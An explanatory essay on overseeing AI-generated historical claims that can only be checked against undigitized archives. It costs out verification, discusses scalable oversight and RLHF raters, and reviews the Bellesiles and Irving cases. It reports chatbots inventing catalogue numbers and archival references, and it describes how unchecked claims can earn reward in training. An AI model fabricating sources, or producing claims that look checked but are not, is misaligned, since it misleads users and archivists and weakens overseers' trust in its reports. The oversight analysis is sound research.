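# Overseeing AI claims that can only be checked in undigitized archives

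## What does it mean for a claim to be cheap to make and expensive to check?

People now use language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to answer questions about the past. The answers often name officials, dates and documents. If a document is online, a doubtful reader can look it up. But much of the historical record is on paper that nobody has scanned, so the reader must either get access to the document or trust the answer. The company that trains the model faces the same choice many thousands of times. This is one instance of a wider problem in AI safety research, which is how people can supervise systems whose work they cannot easily judge.

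Suppose a model writes that on 9 March 1843 Edmund Tarrant, deputy collector of customs at Whitby, reported to London that smugglers had bribed two of his boatmen, and cites "Whitby customs letters, box 14, folder 6". Every detail in this example is invented except the town. A model can write the sentence in about three seconds, but checking it can take anything from hours to weeks, because somebody has to work out which archive would hold such letters, go there or order a copy, and read the handwriting.

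The claim could be wrong in at least two ways that look the same on the screen. If there is no folder 6, the model has produced a fabricated reference. If folder 6 exists and contains a letter from Tarrant about coal duties, the result is a failed verification, because the source is real but doesn't support the claim.

### The two costs

Generation cost (G) is the time and money it takes to produce one claim. Verification cost (V) is the time and money it takes to establish whether one claim is right. The ground truth is the evidence that settles whether the claim is right. For Tarrant, that evidence is an undigitized record, a document with no online image or text. The ratio V/G compares the two costs. A large gap between them is called a verification cost asymmetry, and in this case verification costs much more than generation.

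If, for example, a specialist needs six hours at $50 an hour to check a claim, V is $300. If the model writes the claim in three seconds for a tenth of a cent, V/G is 300,000 in money and 7,200 in time.

Before chatbots, an honest historian did about as much work to make a claim as a reader would do to check it, because both had to go to the archive and read the letter. A box and folder number was therefore some evidence that the writer had been there. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (Ma, 2026) describes the same mechanism in scientific publishing. Producing a plausible paper used to take expertise and labour, which roughly filtered out unreliable work. AI has reduced the work of producing a paper without a matching reduction in the work of checking it. Ma writes about papers and peer reviews, but the argument applies fairly directly to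 archival references. Forgers could always invent a shelfmark, but a convincing one used to require some knowledge of how the archive arranged its boxes.

The trouble depends on the number of claims as well as the ratio. A single false claim about Tarrant is a nuisance, however hard it is to check. Ma's condition for a filter to survive is that the effort per check, multiplied by the number of items, stays within what the community can supply. On the assumed figures, a specialist with 1,500 working hours a year can check 250 claims, while a model can write that many in under thirteen minutes.

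### Wei's three cases

The usual vocabulary for these comparisons comes from AI training, where people mostly talk about tasks that are easier to check than to do. In the essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, AI researcher Jason Wei sorts tasks by how checking compares with solving. A sudoku takes a long time to solve and a moment to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do. Some claims take far longer to check than to propose. For example, anyone can recommend a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years. Wei puts fact-checking an essay in this last group and cites Brandolini's law, the adage that refuting bullshit takes an order of magnitude more energy than producing it. That figure is a joke rather than a measurement, and the ratio for Tarrant's letter would be many times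 higher.

Wei is interested in what this means for training. His "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is "proportional" to how easy it is to check the answers. He breaks verifiability into five conditions, and the Whitby claim meets some of them.

- **Objective truth:** everyone agrees on what a good answer is. The claim does well here, since the letter is in the folder or it is not, though historians may argue over what Tarrant meant.
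- **Fast to verify:** a check takes seconds. The claim fails.
- **Scalable to verify:** many checks can run at once. The claim fails again, because each one needs a reader and a box.
- **Low noise:** the result of the check tracks the quality of the answer closely. A reader with the letter in hand meets this condition. A reader who judges from the sentence alone does not.
- **Continuous reward:** it is easy to rank many answers by how good they are. A single true-or-false claim gives no such ranking, but Wei notes that averaging over many examples can supply one.

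So the obstacle is speed and scale. The truth about Tarrant is as definite as the solution to a sudoku.

Wei's evidence for the law is that most benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems, have been easy to verify and AI has solved them. This evidence has a weakness, which he partly concedes, because benchmarks that fail the first four conditions tend not to become popular. Researchers therefore have few records of how AI performs on tasks that are hard to check, and "proportional" is better read as a tendency than as a formula.

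He also observes, more usefully for archives, that people can change the asymmetry by doing work in advance. Anyone with an answer key can mark a competition mathematics problem, and a good set of test cases lets people check whether a program works without reading it line by line. Sometimes the preparation helps only partly. A list of famous Dutch footballers speeds up checking answers to "name a Dutch soccer player", but it doesn't cover every correct answer.

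Digitization is work of this kind. Suppose that scanning and indexing box 14 costs $3,000 and cuts the cost of a check from $300 to $10. Each later check saves $290, so the scan pays for itself on checking alone at the eleventh claim about that box. A box that attracts two questions in a century would never recover the cost that way, although the archive may have other reasons to scan it. An index without images is like the list of footballers in that it can show that a folder of customs letters exists without showing what Tarrant wrote. Ma proposes similar one-time work for science, a "blueprint", still a prototype, in which authors record how their claims rest on their evidence so that later readers don't have to reconstruct it.

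### Is checking generally easier than producing?

Much of the optimism about supervising advanced AI rests on the idea that its work is easy to check. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, attributes a strong form of this idea to Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback. Wentworth's best guess is that Christiano thinks checking solutions is generally easy, so people can delegate hard work to AI systems, including AI safety research, and judge the results.

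Checking work is often easier than producing it. Reviewing a paper takes less effort than writing one, and investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike describes a model that writes an entire code base. People would struggle to find the subtle bugs in it, but if another model points to a possible bug, deciding whether it is real is much easier than finding it. Gutiérrez (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks*, goes further and calls verification "fundamentally easier than generation".

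Wentworth thinks the intuition that checking is easier than solving comes from a biased sample. In his view, people get it largely from thinking about NP, which is roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. The careful version of the claim is that checking is easier than solving among problems where checking is easy, which he finds much less impressive. For examples outside NP, he points to ordinary purchases. A desk and chair may hold the owner's neck at a bad angle for years before the owner connects the furniture with the pain. A buyer who doesn't know what to look for can't check for this problem, so the maker has little reason to fix it.

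Defenders reply that a checker does not have to rule on every borderline case, because a checker who cannot tell whether the work is good can send it back and ask for something clearer. They add that the checker does not have to catch every fault, since a meaningful chance of catching one is often enough to make delegation worthwhile. Wentworth responds that reviewing looks easy only because reviewers may miss things, and that a producer working against the checker will put the fault wherever the checker is least likely to look.

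Real tasks support both sides. Checking tends to be easy when one piece of evidence settles the matter and the producer can supply it. It tends to be hard when a property has to hold everywhere, as with "this code has no security holes", or when the harm shows up late. Wei's example of an easy check, a website on the scale of Instagram, is easy only if the question is whether the pages load.

How hard a claim is to check can depend on whether the person making it supplies the evidence. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives the example of the product of two 1,000-digit primes. Recovering the primes from the product is practically impossible, but confirming them once somebody supplies them takes a split second. Anyone with a computer can multiply two such primes and claim that the result has exactly two prime factors. A listener who receives only the product has to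 factor it to be sure, but can check the claim almost immediately if the primes come with it.

An archival reference gives the location of the evidence but not the evidence itself. This makes the Whitby claim hard to place in this dispute. It is logically easy to check, since anyone reading the one letter could see whether it mentions the boatmen, but getting to the letter is expensive. A negative claim, such as "Tarrant never complained of smugglers", is harder in Wentworth's sense as well, because the checker has to read everything Tarrant wrote that survives, and even then can't rule out a complaint in papers that have been lost.

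In mathematics, by comparison, a computer can do much of the checking for almost nothing. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, measured the files that OpenAI released in August 2026 with ten new mathematical results. The machine-checkable proofs came to 20.6 megabytes, 379 times the size of the 55.6 kilobytes of statements that a person had to read to see whether the computer had proved the theorem people cared about. Yet those statements contained 218 specially written definitions, and few specialists could judge them. Four weeks after the release, mathematicians were still arguing about one of the ten results. Kallel and El Louadi conclude that free proof-checking moves the burden onto expert readers, where it stays.

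Archival claims similarly have parts that are easy to check and parts that are hard to check. A catalogue search may quickly confirm that box 14 exists, but checking the model's account of the letter inside takes more work. The difficulty has a different cause, however. Kallel and El Louadi argue that no machine could ever take over the expert's judgement of what a formal statement means, whereas a machine could in principle read a customs letter once somebody has photographed it.

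### A claim about the past that anyone can recompute

Some claims about the past are easy to check even when the records are gone. In 2000 the US standards agency NIST published a set of elliptic curves, the equations behind a widely used form of digital signature. Each came with a "seed", a starting number from which a fixed procedure derives part of the curve. The National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without explanation, and some cryptographers suspected that it had picked them to produce curves it could break.

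Searching for records did not reveal where the seeds came from. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, recounts that the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein emailed Jerry Solinas of the NSA in 2014 to ask about their origin. Solinas recalled scrambling a humorous English sentence into numbers but could not remember the sentence. According to a recollection quoted in Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the colleague who wrote the code had also forgotten the details, and they had not been able to find archives. Solinas died in 2023. Later that year, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda offered a bounty for the answer, worth $36,864 if the winner gave it to charity, according to Robinson (2026), in *A Good Day for Cryptography*.

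In October 2026 an internal version of Anthropic's model Claude found the origin of the NIST elliptic curve seeds in under 30 minutes, according to *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026). The seeds came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator, rather than from a sentence. Somebody had started the generator from the computer's clock.

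Nobody had to trust the model's claim, because the procedure could be repeated. In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) describes writing his own program to do this. When the generator starts with the time 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997 and produces candidate seeds of 20 bytes each, the 1,842nd is the published seed of P-256, one of the NIST curves. Valsorda calculates that all the possible clock times in 1997 and 1998, with a generous allowance for rejected candidates, give about 2³⁰ possible seeds. A 20-byte number can take 2¹⁶⁰ values, so the probability that an unrelated seed would appear among those 2³⁰ seeds by chance is about one in 2¹³⁰. He published his confirmation within two days of receiving the claim.

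The check took little work because the process was mechanical and its complete output was still available online. But the procedure yields roughly twice as many valid seeds as NIST and the other standards body involved published, and Valsorda found no good explanation for the ones left out. The cause could be a bug or a further rule that nobody wrote down. Finding out might well require searching an archive for a notebook or memo from 1997.

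Recomputation can also confirm a detail of a claim without confirming the part that matters. If the model had added that Tarrant wrote on a Thursday, any calendar program would show that 9 March 1843 was a Thursday, but that would not show that the letter exists.

### Where human feedback comes in

Developers shape chatbots partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A model writes two or more answers to the same question, and a human rater marks the best one. The developer uses many such judgements to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers raters will prefer. The chatbot, called the policy in this setting, then writes many more answers. The reward model scores them, and training adjusts the policy towards the kind of answers that score well.

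Oversight here means that the people in that loop can find out whether an answer is right and make the training reflect what they found. They can do this for a sudoku. For the Whitby claim, a rater might see the sentence about Tarrant beside an abstention, such as "I cannot confirm any such letter." The rater works at a screen and cannot open box 14. Whichever answer the rater prefers, the preference is a judgement about how the two answers read, but it enters the reward model's training data in the same form as a judgement that somebody had checked.

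## What does it take to check a claim against paper records?

A rater at a screen can't look for Tarrant's letter, but someone with time and money can. That person must answer four questions, each of which usually takes more time and money than the one before.

1. **Does the reference exist?** Some archive must have a collection called "Whitby customs letters" with a box 14 and a folder 6. If the archive's catalogue lists folders, a search takes minutes.
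2. **Does the document exist?** Somebody has to open folder 6 and look for a letter from Tarrant dated 9 March 1843.
3. **Does it say this?** Somebody has to read the handwriting and find the smugglers, the boatmen and the bribe.
4. **Does it support the conclusion?** Tarrant may have been passing on a rumour, and he may have withdrawn it a week later. To find out, the checker has to read the letters around it.

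A check that stops early can mislead, since even a real letter that mentions a bribe doesn't establish that anybody took one.

### How much is online

If a scan of the letter is online, the checker can skip most of the work, but this is rare. The US National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) keeps the federal government's permanent records. According to NARA's *National Archives by the Numbers*, it held 13.5 billion pieces of paper in April 2026 and had about 500 million digitized pages in its online catalogue. It employed 2,384 people, or one for every 5.7 million pieces of paper.

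NARA's *Record Group Explorer* puts the share of textual pages online at 3.78% in the same month. NARA counted the 462 million scans but estimated the total number of pages by multiplying the volume of its textual records by 2,500 pages per cubic foot. If the average box holds fewer pages per cubic foot, the true share is somewhat higher. The share has risen from about two percent in 2024, according to the head of the agency in NARA's *Expanding Access at the National Archives*.

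Other countries are in a similar position. The National Archives, the UK government's archive at Kew in west London, has "over 5%" of its records online according to its *What's online*, and Wood's *How and why The National Archives moves documents offsite* puts the digitized share at less than 10%. The National Archives of Australia holds over 52 million items, according to its *Annual Report 2024–25* (2025). A four-year Australian programme for fragile and heavily used records described and digitized 1.7 million items, equal to about 3% of that total.

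Archives tend to scan popular records first, so these percentages are not the odds that a checker will find a given document online. The scanned British records include wills, censuses and Cabinet papers, so a claim about a Cabinet meeting in 1950 may take a few clicks to check. A model can just as easily write about records that few people order. Wood's storage figures show how uneven the demand is. About 30% of the documents are in a salt mine in Cheshire, where the archive sends mainly scanned originals and rarely ordered series. Documents from the mine made up only 3% of the 368,044 that staff brought to readers in 2023–24.

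Staff time is limited too. NARA fulfilled 84,241 off-site reference requests in 2024, not counting requests for veterans' records. A model that writes a claim every three seconds could produce that many in about 70 hours.

### From the citation to the box

The reference to "Whitby customs letters" doesn't name an archive, so the checker has to work out which one it means. A local officer's letters to London might have ended up in a national archive, a county record office or a museum. The copy Tarrant's office kept might be in a different place from the letter he sent.

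Local archives will search their records on request, within limits. Cumbria Archives' *Ordering copies, searches and charges* offers each customer one free search of up to 30 minutes, provided the request is specific, and rules out research projects. According to Middlesbrough Council's *Complex searches*, its archive charges £30 an hour for research, up to a maximum of three hours, and may take 15 working days.

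A correct reference can go out of date when records move. NARA's *Researcher Updates* (2026) announces that the agency will close its archives in Chicago and San Francisco, and that the San Francisco records will go to five other sites. Moves also make records temporarily unavailable to checkers. NARA closed the records of the New Deal agencies on 28 April 2025 to move them to Kansas City, and expected to reopen them on 8 September.

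Once the checker has the right archive, the next step is to read the finding aid, the archive's description of a collection. How much this settles depends on how detailed it is. NARA describes its holdings in layers:

- A record group holds the records of one major agency, such as the Bureau of the Census.
- A series is a set of related records within it. One Post Office series, for example, is called "Reports of Site Locations, 1837–1950".
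- A file unit is roughly a folder.
- An item is a single document.

NARA announced in *95%* (2016) that its online catalogue described 95% of its holdings, up from 19% in 2003. But the 95% figure refers to descriptions of whole series, and a single entry can cover thousands of letters. According to NARA's *National Archives Catalog Guide for Genealogists and Family Historians*, most descriptions do not include individual names. A search for "Tarrant" in a catalogue like this would probably find nothing, whether or not he wrote the letter.

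For a checker, the lack of item-level listings matters almost as much as the lack of scans. If an archive listed every letter with its date and author, anyone could find out from home whether Tarrant's letter exists, and would need the document only to see what it says. A series description can show that an archive has customs letters from the right years, but not much more. It can also make a false reference harder to spot, because a model that has learned the names of real series can attach an invented letter to one of them.

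Archives also hold many records that their catalogues don't yet list. According to NARA's *FY 2024 Annual Performance Report* (2025), the agency had processed 90% of its unclassified holdings. The UK National Archives had received 8.2 million military personnel records by about the start of 2026, but only about 2.6 million were searchable in its catalogue, so a search for one of them would have failed about two times in three. Australia added almost a million records to its online search in 2024–25, all of which a search the year before would have missed.

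The box may not be where it should be. A researcher at NARA uses a four-part form called a pull slip to request records. A staff member approves the slip, fetches the box and leaves one part of the form on the shelf in its place. When the box goes back, somebody fills in the "refiled by" field. Outside auditors examined 250 slips for the NARA Office of Inspector General's *Audit of NARA's Research Room Activities* (2025) and found 381 faults. Among the 225 standard slips, the "refiled by" field was faulty 75 times, and 69 of those cases came from three sites.

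The auditors did not pick a statistical sample of slips, and they were testing paperwork rather than looking for misplaced boxes. But they concluded that if part of a record went missing, NARA could not fully investigate who had accessed it. So if Tarrant's letter isn't in folder 6, it may never have existed, or a reader may have put it back in folder 7 in 1988.

### Getting to see the document

The checker can now visit the archive or order a copy. Visitors to Kew need a reader's ticket, which requires two forms of identification. According to The National Archives' *Researching in our reading rooms*, they can order up to 12 documents in advance with at least four working days' notice. The notice gives staff time to bring documents from off-site stores such as the salt mine, 185 miles away.

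In the United States, NARA's *Frequently Asked Questions Related to In-Person Research* recommends contacting staff at least four weeks before a visit. Outside the Washington area, researchers must consult staff beforehand and have their boxes pulled in advance. The wait is much shorter on site. At NARA's large facility in College Park, Maryland, staff fetch records five times a day on weekdays and aim to deliver them within an hour, according to NARA's *Federal Agency Access to Textual Records in College Park, Maryland*. For most people, the main burdens of a visit are therefore planning, travel and days away from other work.

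Ordering a copy is cheaper but slower. Every order starts with a "page check", which costs £9.92, according to The National Archives' *Record copying*. A staff member looks at the document, judges whether the information can be found and copied, and gives a quote. Under The National Archives' *Terms and conditions for record copying*, the page check normally takes up to 10 working days and the copying up to 14 more. The archive estimates about 29 working days, or nearly six weeks, for the whole process. Each digital page up to A3 size costs £1.52, according to The National Archives' *Our fees*. In the US, a fee schedule from NARA (2018) sets the price at 80 cents a page, with a minimum order of $20.

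These prices are low because the customer has already worked out where to look. A page check is only for people who have good reason to think that the document contains the information and that staff will find it easily. The archive keeps the £9.92 even if staff can't find the information. A customer who doesn't know where to look can instead pay for a search at £38.95 per 15 minutes, or £155.80 an hour. That fee covers the time spent looking, so the archive gives no refund if it doesn't hold the record.

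### Reading and interpreting it

The copying staff at Kew specialize in digitization and, the archive tells customers, "have no expert knowledge" of what the documents contain. Customers have to interpret the images themselves.

The difficulty depends on the document. A practised reader could probably read an English official's handwriting from 1843 without much trouble. Older records take more training to read, and many English court records before 1733 are in Latin. Dates can also mislead. If Tarrant had lived a century earlier, a letter written on 9 March 1743 by modern reckoning would have been dated 1742, because the English year then began on 25 March. An untrained checker could reject the right letter because its date looked wrong.

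Judging whether the letter supports the conclusion can mean repeating the process for other records. Suppose Tarrant writes that "the men are said to have had money of the smugglers". To find out whether this was true, the checker would want the reply from London, the records of any inquiry that followed and perhaps the boatmen's service records. Each could be in a different series or archive and require its own page check and wait.

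### Why refuting costs more than confirming

If a letter is equally likely to be in any of 40 boxes, a checker who opens them one at a time will open 20.5 boxes on average to find it. If the letter isn't there, the checker has to open all 40 to be sure. Most unsuccessful searches stop sooner, so the letter may still be in an unopened box.

This chance is easy to calculate. Let p be the probability, before the search, that the record exists, and let s be the share of the places it could be that the search covers. A search can come up empty in two ways. Either the record exists but is somewhere the checker didn't look, which has probability p(1−s), or it doesn't exist, which has probability 1−p. Together these come to 1−ps, so the probability that the record exists after an empty search is

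p(1−s) / (1−ps).

With p = 0.5 and s = 0.8, the chance that the letter exists despite an empty search is 0.1/0.6, or about 17%. Of 1,000 claims like this one, 500 of the letters exist and the searches find 400 of them. The other 600 searches find nothing, though the letter exists in 100 of those cases. The checker has to search about 95% of the places to bring the chance below 5%, and about 99% to bring it below 1%.

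The formula holds only if a checker who opens the right box notices the letter. If tired readers overlook it one time in ten, covering 80% of the boxes amounts to covering 72%, and the remaining probability rises to about 22%. Lost records also limit what a search can rule out. If a tenth of the places the letter could have been have since burned or been pulped, even a perfect search of the rest leaves a 9% chance that Tarrant ever wrote it.

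The starting probability matters at least as much as the search. With s still at 0.8, an empty search leaves a 64% chance that the record exists if p was 0.9, but only 2% if p was 0.1. A checker with good reason to distrust the source can therefore stop much earlier. That distrust needs evidence, and the best evidence of how often a model invents letters is a set of earlier claims that somebody checked.

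Sometimes one document is enough to show that a claim is wrong as written, such as a staff list showing that somebody else was deputy collector at Whitby in March 1843. Negative answers are also manageable when one central set of records should contain every case. For example, the National Archives' *Record-copying fees* lists a "Letter of No Evidence" of naturalisation at £27.15. A negative answer is harder to establish for bribes paid to boatmen, because nobody kept a central register of them.

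Refuting the reference also takes much less work than refuting the claim. The reference points to a single folder, so a checker only has to open it and see whether the letter is there. The claim is about what happened in Whitby, and evidence for it could be in any of the other boxes.

### One claim, costed

Suppose the Whitby letters are at Kew, the catalogue lists boxes but not letters, and Tarrant's letter is four pages long. The fees below are what the archive charges. The checker's time costs £30 an hour, Middlesbrough's research rate. The hours are guesses: half an hour to search the catalogue, an hour to read the letter, and an hour and a half to go through a box.

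In the confirming version, the letter is at the cited location and the checker orders a copy. In the refuting version, the page check doesn't find it. The checker still thinks there is an even chance that the letter is in one of 40 other boxes, and searches 32 of them in person.

| | Confirming | Refuting |
|---|---|---|
| Catalogue search | £15.00 | £15.00 |
| Page check | £9.92 | £9.92 |
| Copy of four pages | £6.08 | none |
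| Reading the letter | £30.00 | none |
| Searching 32 boxes (48 hours) | none | £1,440.00 |
| **Total** | **£61.00** | **£1,464.92** |
| **Time taken** | about 29 working days | up to 10 working days, then about 7 days of reading |

The refuting version costs 24 times as much, excluding train fares and hotel bills, and still leaves a 17% chance that the letter exists. Searching six more boxes would reduce that chance to below 5% and add £270 to the cost. If the checker paid the archive's search rate instead of £30 an hour, the 48 hours alone would cost £7,478.40. The ratio depends heavily on the number of boxes. If there were only five, searching four would take six hours and cost £180, and the refuting version would cost about £205 in total.

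The confirming version also shows what it costs to answer each of the four questions. The catalogue search costs £15 and shows at most that box 14 exists. After the page check, the checker has spent £24.92 and has a fair idea whether the letter is there. Finding out what it says brings the total to £61. If the checker then needs ten pages of neighbouring letters and another hour to judge whether Tarrant was right about the bribe, the total rises to £106.20.

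When the page check fails, the checker can also stop there, having spent £24.92, and record that the reference does not support the claim. That is a reasonable verdict on the reference, although the staff member who looked was not an expert and may have missed the letter. It does not settle whether smugglers bribed the boatmen. Anyone paying for thousands of checks has a strong reason to stop there, and a true claim with the wrong folder number would then get the same mark as an invented one.

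## How have false archival claims been caught, before and since chatbots?

Few people would pay for a search of 32 boxes to check somebody else's footnote, but around 2000 two groups did checks on that scale. One examined a prize-winning history of guns, and the other worked on a libel trial. Both found false claims that had been in print for years.

### The guns of *Arming America*

Michael Bellesiles, a historian at Emory University, argued in *Arming America* (2000) that few Americans owned guns before the middle of the 19th century. Much of his evidence came from probate inventories, lists of what people owned when they died. He reported that only 14.7% of the inventories he had read from 1765 to 1790 included a gun. He first made the argument in a 1996 article, which won a prize as the year's best in the *Journal of American History*. The book won the Bancroft Prize, a leading award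 for American history, in April 2001.

By then James Lindgren, a law professor at Northwestern University, had spent some months counting the inventories again with Justin Heather. *Fall from Grace* (Lindgren 2002) reports that 54% of 813 detailed inventories of men's estates from 1774 listed guns. The review also shows that some claims in a book can take much more work to check than others.

The easiest check required only arithmetic. Bellesiles reported guns in 14.2% of frontier inventories and 18.3% of Southern ones, and the frontier was the only region below his national average of 14.7%. His 1,200 frontier inventories, half a percentage point below the average, could offset only about 167 Southern ones, which were 3.6 points above it (1,200 × 0.5 / 3.6), or about 200 allowing for rounding. Sixteen Southern counties would have produced thousands of inventories over those 26 years, so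 the average was impossible. In Lindgren's view, the journal might have prevented the whole scandal in 1996 by asking how many inventories each percentage was based on.

The records for Providence, Rhode Island, are in print, so checking Bellesiles's claims about the city meant going to a library. He had counted women as men and counted guns in about a hundred wills that never existed. Lindgren thinks an hour with the published volumes would have exposed the basic errors.

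Bellesiles listed 45 estates with guns in Vermont's manuscript records, and Lindgren and Heather found 70 more that he had missed. He also cited the courthouse of Gloucester County, Vermont, a county that does not exist. When *The Yale Law Journal* published Lindgren's review, its editors added a note that they had not checked the review's citations to the Vermont manuscripts.

The San Francisco claim took the most effort to check. Bellesiles said he had read the city's probate inventories from the 1850s at the Superior Court. The court, after repeated inquiries, replied that the earthquake and fire of 1906 had destroyed them. Between July and September 2001, Lindgren also asked several libraries and the California Genealogical Society, and none knew of a surviving set. A checker can seldom show this firmly that records don't exist, but here one well-known disaster had destroyed the whole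 series.

In January 2002 Bellesiles announced that he had found some of the San Francisco inventories in an archive in neighbouring Contra Costa County. Checking this claim required a new search. Lindgren went to the archive and found more than a hundred documents in the original files showing that the estates belonged to Contra Costa. According to History News Network, Bellesiles replied that he had mistaken one county's records for the other's. He hoped the mistake was understandable because many of the documents mentioned the San Francisco probate district.

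Nobody could audit the original count, either. Bellesiles had recorded more than 11,000 inventories as tick marks on legal pads, and he said a flood in his office had destroyed the pads. Anyone who doubted a percentage had to recount the records.

### What the Emory inquiry could establish

Emory appointed three historians from other universities to investigate Michael Bellesiles, and they employed a research assistant. *Report of the Investigative Committee in the matter of Professor Michael Bellesiles* (Katz, Gray and Ulrich, 2002) describes the assistant's attempt to reproduce his Massachusetts figures.

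In Suffolk County, which includes Boston, she found no usable inventories for the 1850s. In Essex County they survived only as loose papers filed by name, so she had to find names in a bound volume and call up the files one at a time. Ten files yielded six inventories and one gun. In Plymouth County, where the work was easier, she read 100 inventories from 1858–59 and found guns in nine, while Bellesiles had reported 19.2% for the rural northern coast and 25% for the urban part. His figures here were too high rather than too low, which still hurt his argument, because he claimed that ownership had been rising.

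The assistant visited an archive in Worcester to find the source for a table of privately owned guns in Massachusetts, but nobody there could find it that day. The committee could not tell whether the source did not exist, had been cited incorrectly or had been misfiled. A checker who fails to find Tarrant's letter faces the same three possibilities.

The committee found evidence of falsification in the book's main probate table and called the work on probate and militia records "unprofessional and misleading". It could not prove that Bellesiles had invented his California research, and it attributed the errors in the Providence figures to carelessness. It also found that one of the best-known corrections was still partly wrong after two years of argument by specialists. Lindgren had accused Bellesiles of turning a militia company that was 57% armed into one that was 57% unarmed, but a 1746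 letter showed that 57 men in the company did lack guns. Bellesiles had the right number but had applied it to the whole Connecticut force, about 81% of which was armed in the surviving returns.

Emory released the report in October 2002, and Bellesiles resigned the same day, according to Boston 1775's *Arming America* (2020). Columbia University later withdrew the Bancroft Prize from Bellesiles's book, *Arming America*. It is the only book to have won the prize and lost it, as Bunk notes in *The Historical Profession's Greatest Modern Scandal, Two Decades Later*.

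The total cost of the checking is unknown because many people shared the work. The Searle Fund at Northwestern paid for Lindgren's review, Emory commissioned the inquiry, and librarians in California answered questions as part of their jobs. Others worked in their own time. One critic, quoted in a post on the forum Democratic Underground, claimed to have spent "thousands of hours" over two years following the book's citations. That is a partisan's own estimate, reported second-hand, but even 2,000 hours would cost $100,000 at the $50 an hour assumed earlier.

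People put in this much work because the book was about guns. The National Rifle Association attacked it before publication, and the most persistent early critic, Clayton Cramer, wrote for conservative magazines. Lindgren had different motives, since he disliked guns and had written in favour of gun control. Historians with no stake in the dispute mostly did not challenge the figures. A reviewer in Christianity Today (2002) admitted leaving the probate records out of an earlier review because of doubts about how compelling they were. After Lindgren and Heather published their recount, the reviewer was ashamed of not having thought it through.

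### Following David Irving's footnotes

In the second case, the motive for checking came from libel law. David Irving was a British writer on Nazi Germany with a reputation for finding documents that academic historians had missed. The American historian Deborah Lipstadt called him a Holocaust denier in *Denying the Holocaust* (1993), and in 1996 he sued her and her British publisher, Penguin, for libel. English law required the defendants to prove that what she had written was substantially true, so they had to show that Irving had distorted the evidence deliberately rather than by mistake.

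The defence hired Richard Evans, a historian of modern Germany at Cambridge. He and two research assistants spent about two years tracing Irving's claims back to the documents, and he wrote a report of more than 700 pages. Full-time work by all three would have taken about 9,000 hours, at 1,500 hours each per year, but the true figure was probably much lower because Evans also had a university job. Unlike an ordinary reader, the defence also had access to Irving's own papers, which the rules of the court obliged him to hand over.

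Many of Irving's references were to real documents, so someone who checked only the catalogue would have accepted them. One was the handwritten telephone log of Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS. On 30 November 1941 Himmler noted that a transport of Jews from Berlin was not to be liquidated. Irving presented this as evidence that Hitler had ordered the protection of Jews in general. The next day Himmler noted that administrative leaders of the SS "have to stay". Irving read the German word *haben* ("have") as *Juden* ("Jews") and reported an instruction that Jews were to stay where they were. To find these errors, a checker had to read the first note in context and decipher Himmler's handwriting in the second.

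In April 2000 the judge, Charles Gray, ruled that Irving had persistently and deliberately misrepresented historical evidence. Press reports put the cost of the defence at about £2 million, which also covered lawyers and several other expert witnesses. Penguin paid much of it, and donors helped pay for Lipstadt's defence. The court ordered Irving to pay an initial £150,000 towards the costs. He did not pay and was declared bankrupt in 2002.

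Historians had challenged some of Irving's claims since the 1970s, and the log was part of the evidence they argued about. But no one systematically checked his footnotes until a publisher risked losing a lawsuit without such a check.

### Invented references in the inbox

Archivists now get emails containing false references from people who believe they are real. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), whose records of wars and prisoners many researchers use, published a warning about this in December 2025, according to Library Learning Space (2026). ICRC's *Important notice* tells readers that chatbots may invent catalogue numbers, document descriptions and even entire platforms. It directs them to the online catalogue and to published scholarship that cites the archive.

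In the notice, the ICRC also assures readers that if staff can't find a reference, this does not mean the organization is withholding information. A false reference can evidently waste staff time and reduce trust in an archive, because a user with a precise catalogue number may suspect the archivist before the chatbot.

The Library of Virginia estimates that 15% of the reference questions it receives by email are generated by ChatGPT, according to Vergano's *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals*. The estimate covers all ChatGPT-generated questions, and only some of those contain invented citations, so it doesn't measure how many enquirers ask for records that don't exist.

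Some of the invented citations are to published works and others to unique documents. Sarah Falls, who is in charge of researcher engagement at the library, told Vergano that "it is much harder to prove that a unique record doesn't exist". A published book should appear in many catalogues, so its absence from all of them is strong evidence that it doesn't exist, whereas a single letter may be in a folder that nobody has listed.

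The library plans to ask researchers to vet their sources and to disclose when one came from AI. It will probably also tell them that it must limit the time staff spend on verification. The formula for an empty search shows how these measures would work together. If a record has an even chance of existing and a time limit cuts the search from 80% of the possible places to 30%, the chance that it exists after an empty search rises from 17% to 41%. Staff could then say little more than "we did not find it". But if the user discloses that the reference came from a chatbot, and past checks have shown that only one in ten such references is real, the same short search leaves a chance of about 7%. Disclosure takes a few seconds and could save staff most of a search, provided that somebody has measured how often chatbot references are real.

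Staff at the Hagley Museum and Library in Delaware have also seen a sharp rise in the use of chatbots to write reference questions. *AI for Archival Research?* (McQuirter, 2026) reports that the tools are helpfully bringing Hagley's collections to the attention of people who might not have noticed them before. But they also list material that does not exist, along with new acquisitions that the staff have not yet processed. A researcher working from home who follows McQuirter's advice and checks Hagley's databases might not find an unprocessed collection there, and could mistake it for an invented one.

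Better numbers than these are scarce. In June 2026, the University of Michigan convened thirty archivists, scholars and technologists to discuss AI and archival reference work. The organizers started from the view that the effects "have not been fully explored". The Bentley Historical Library's *Archivists in the Loop*, the page announcing the event, describes the existing workload of reference staff as known "anecdotally". Courtney, Farrell and Johnston (2026), in *Archivists in the Loop*, set out the themes and recommendations of the meeting, which covered reference work, access systems and users' changing needs.

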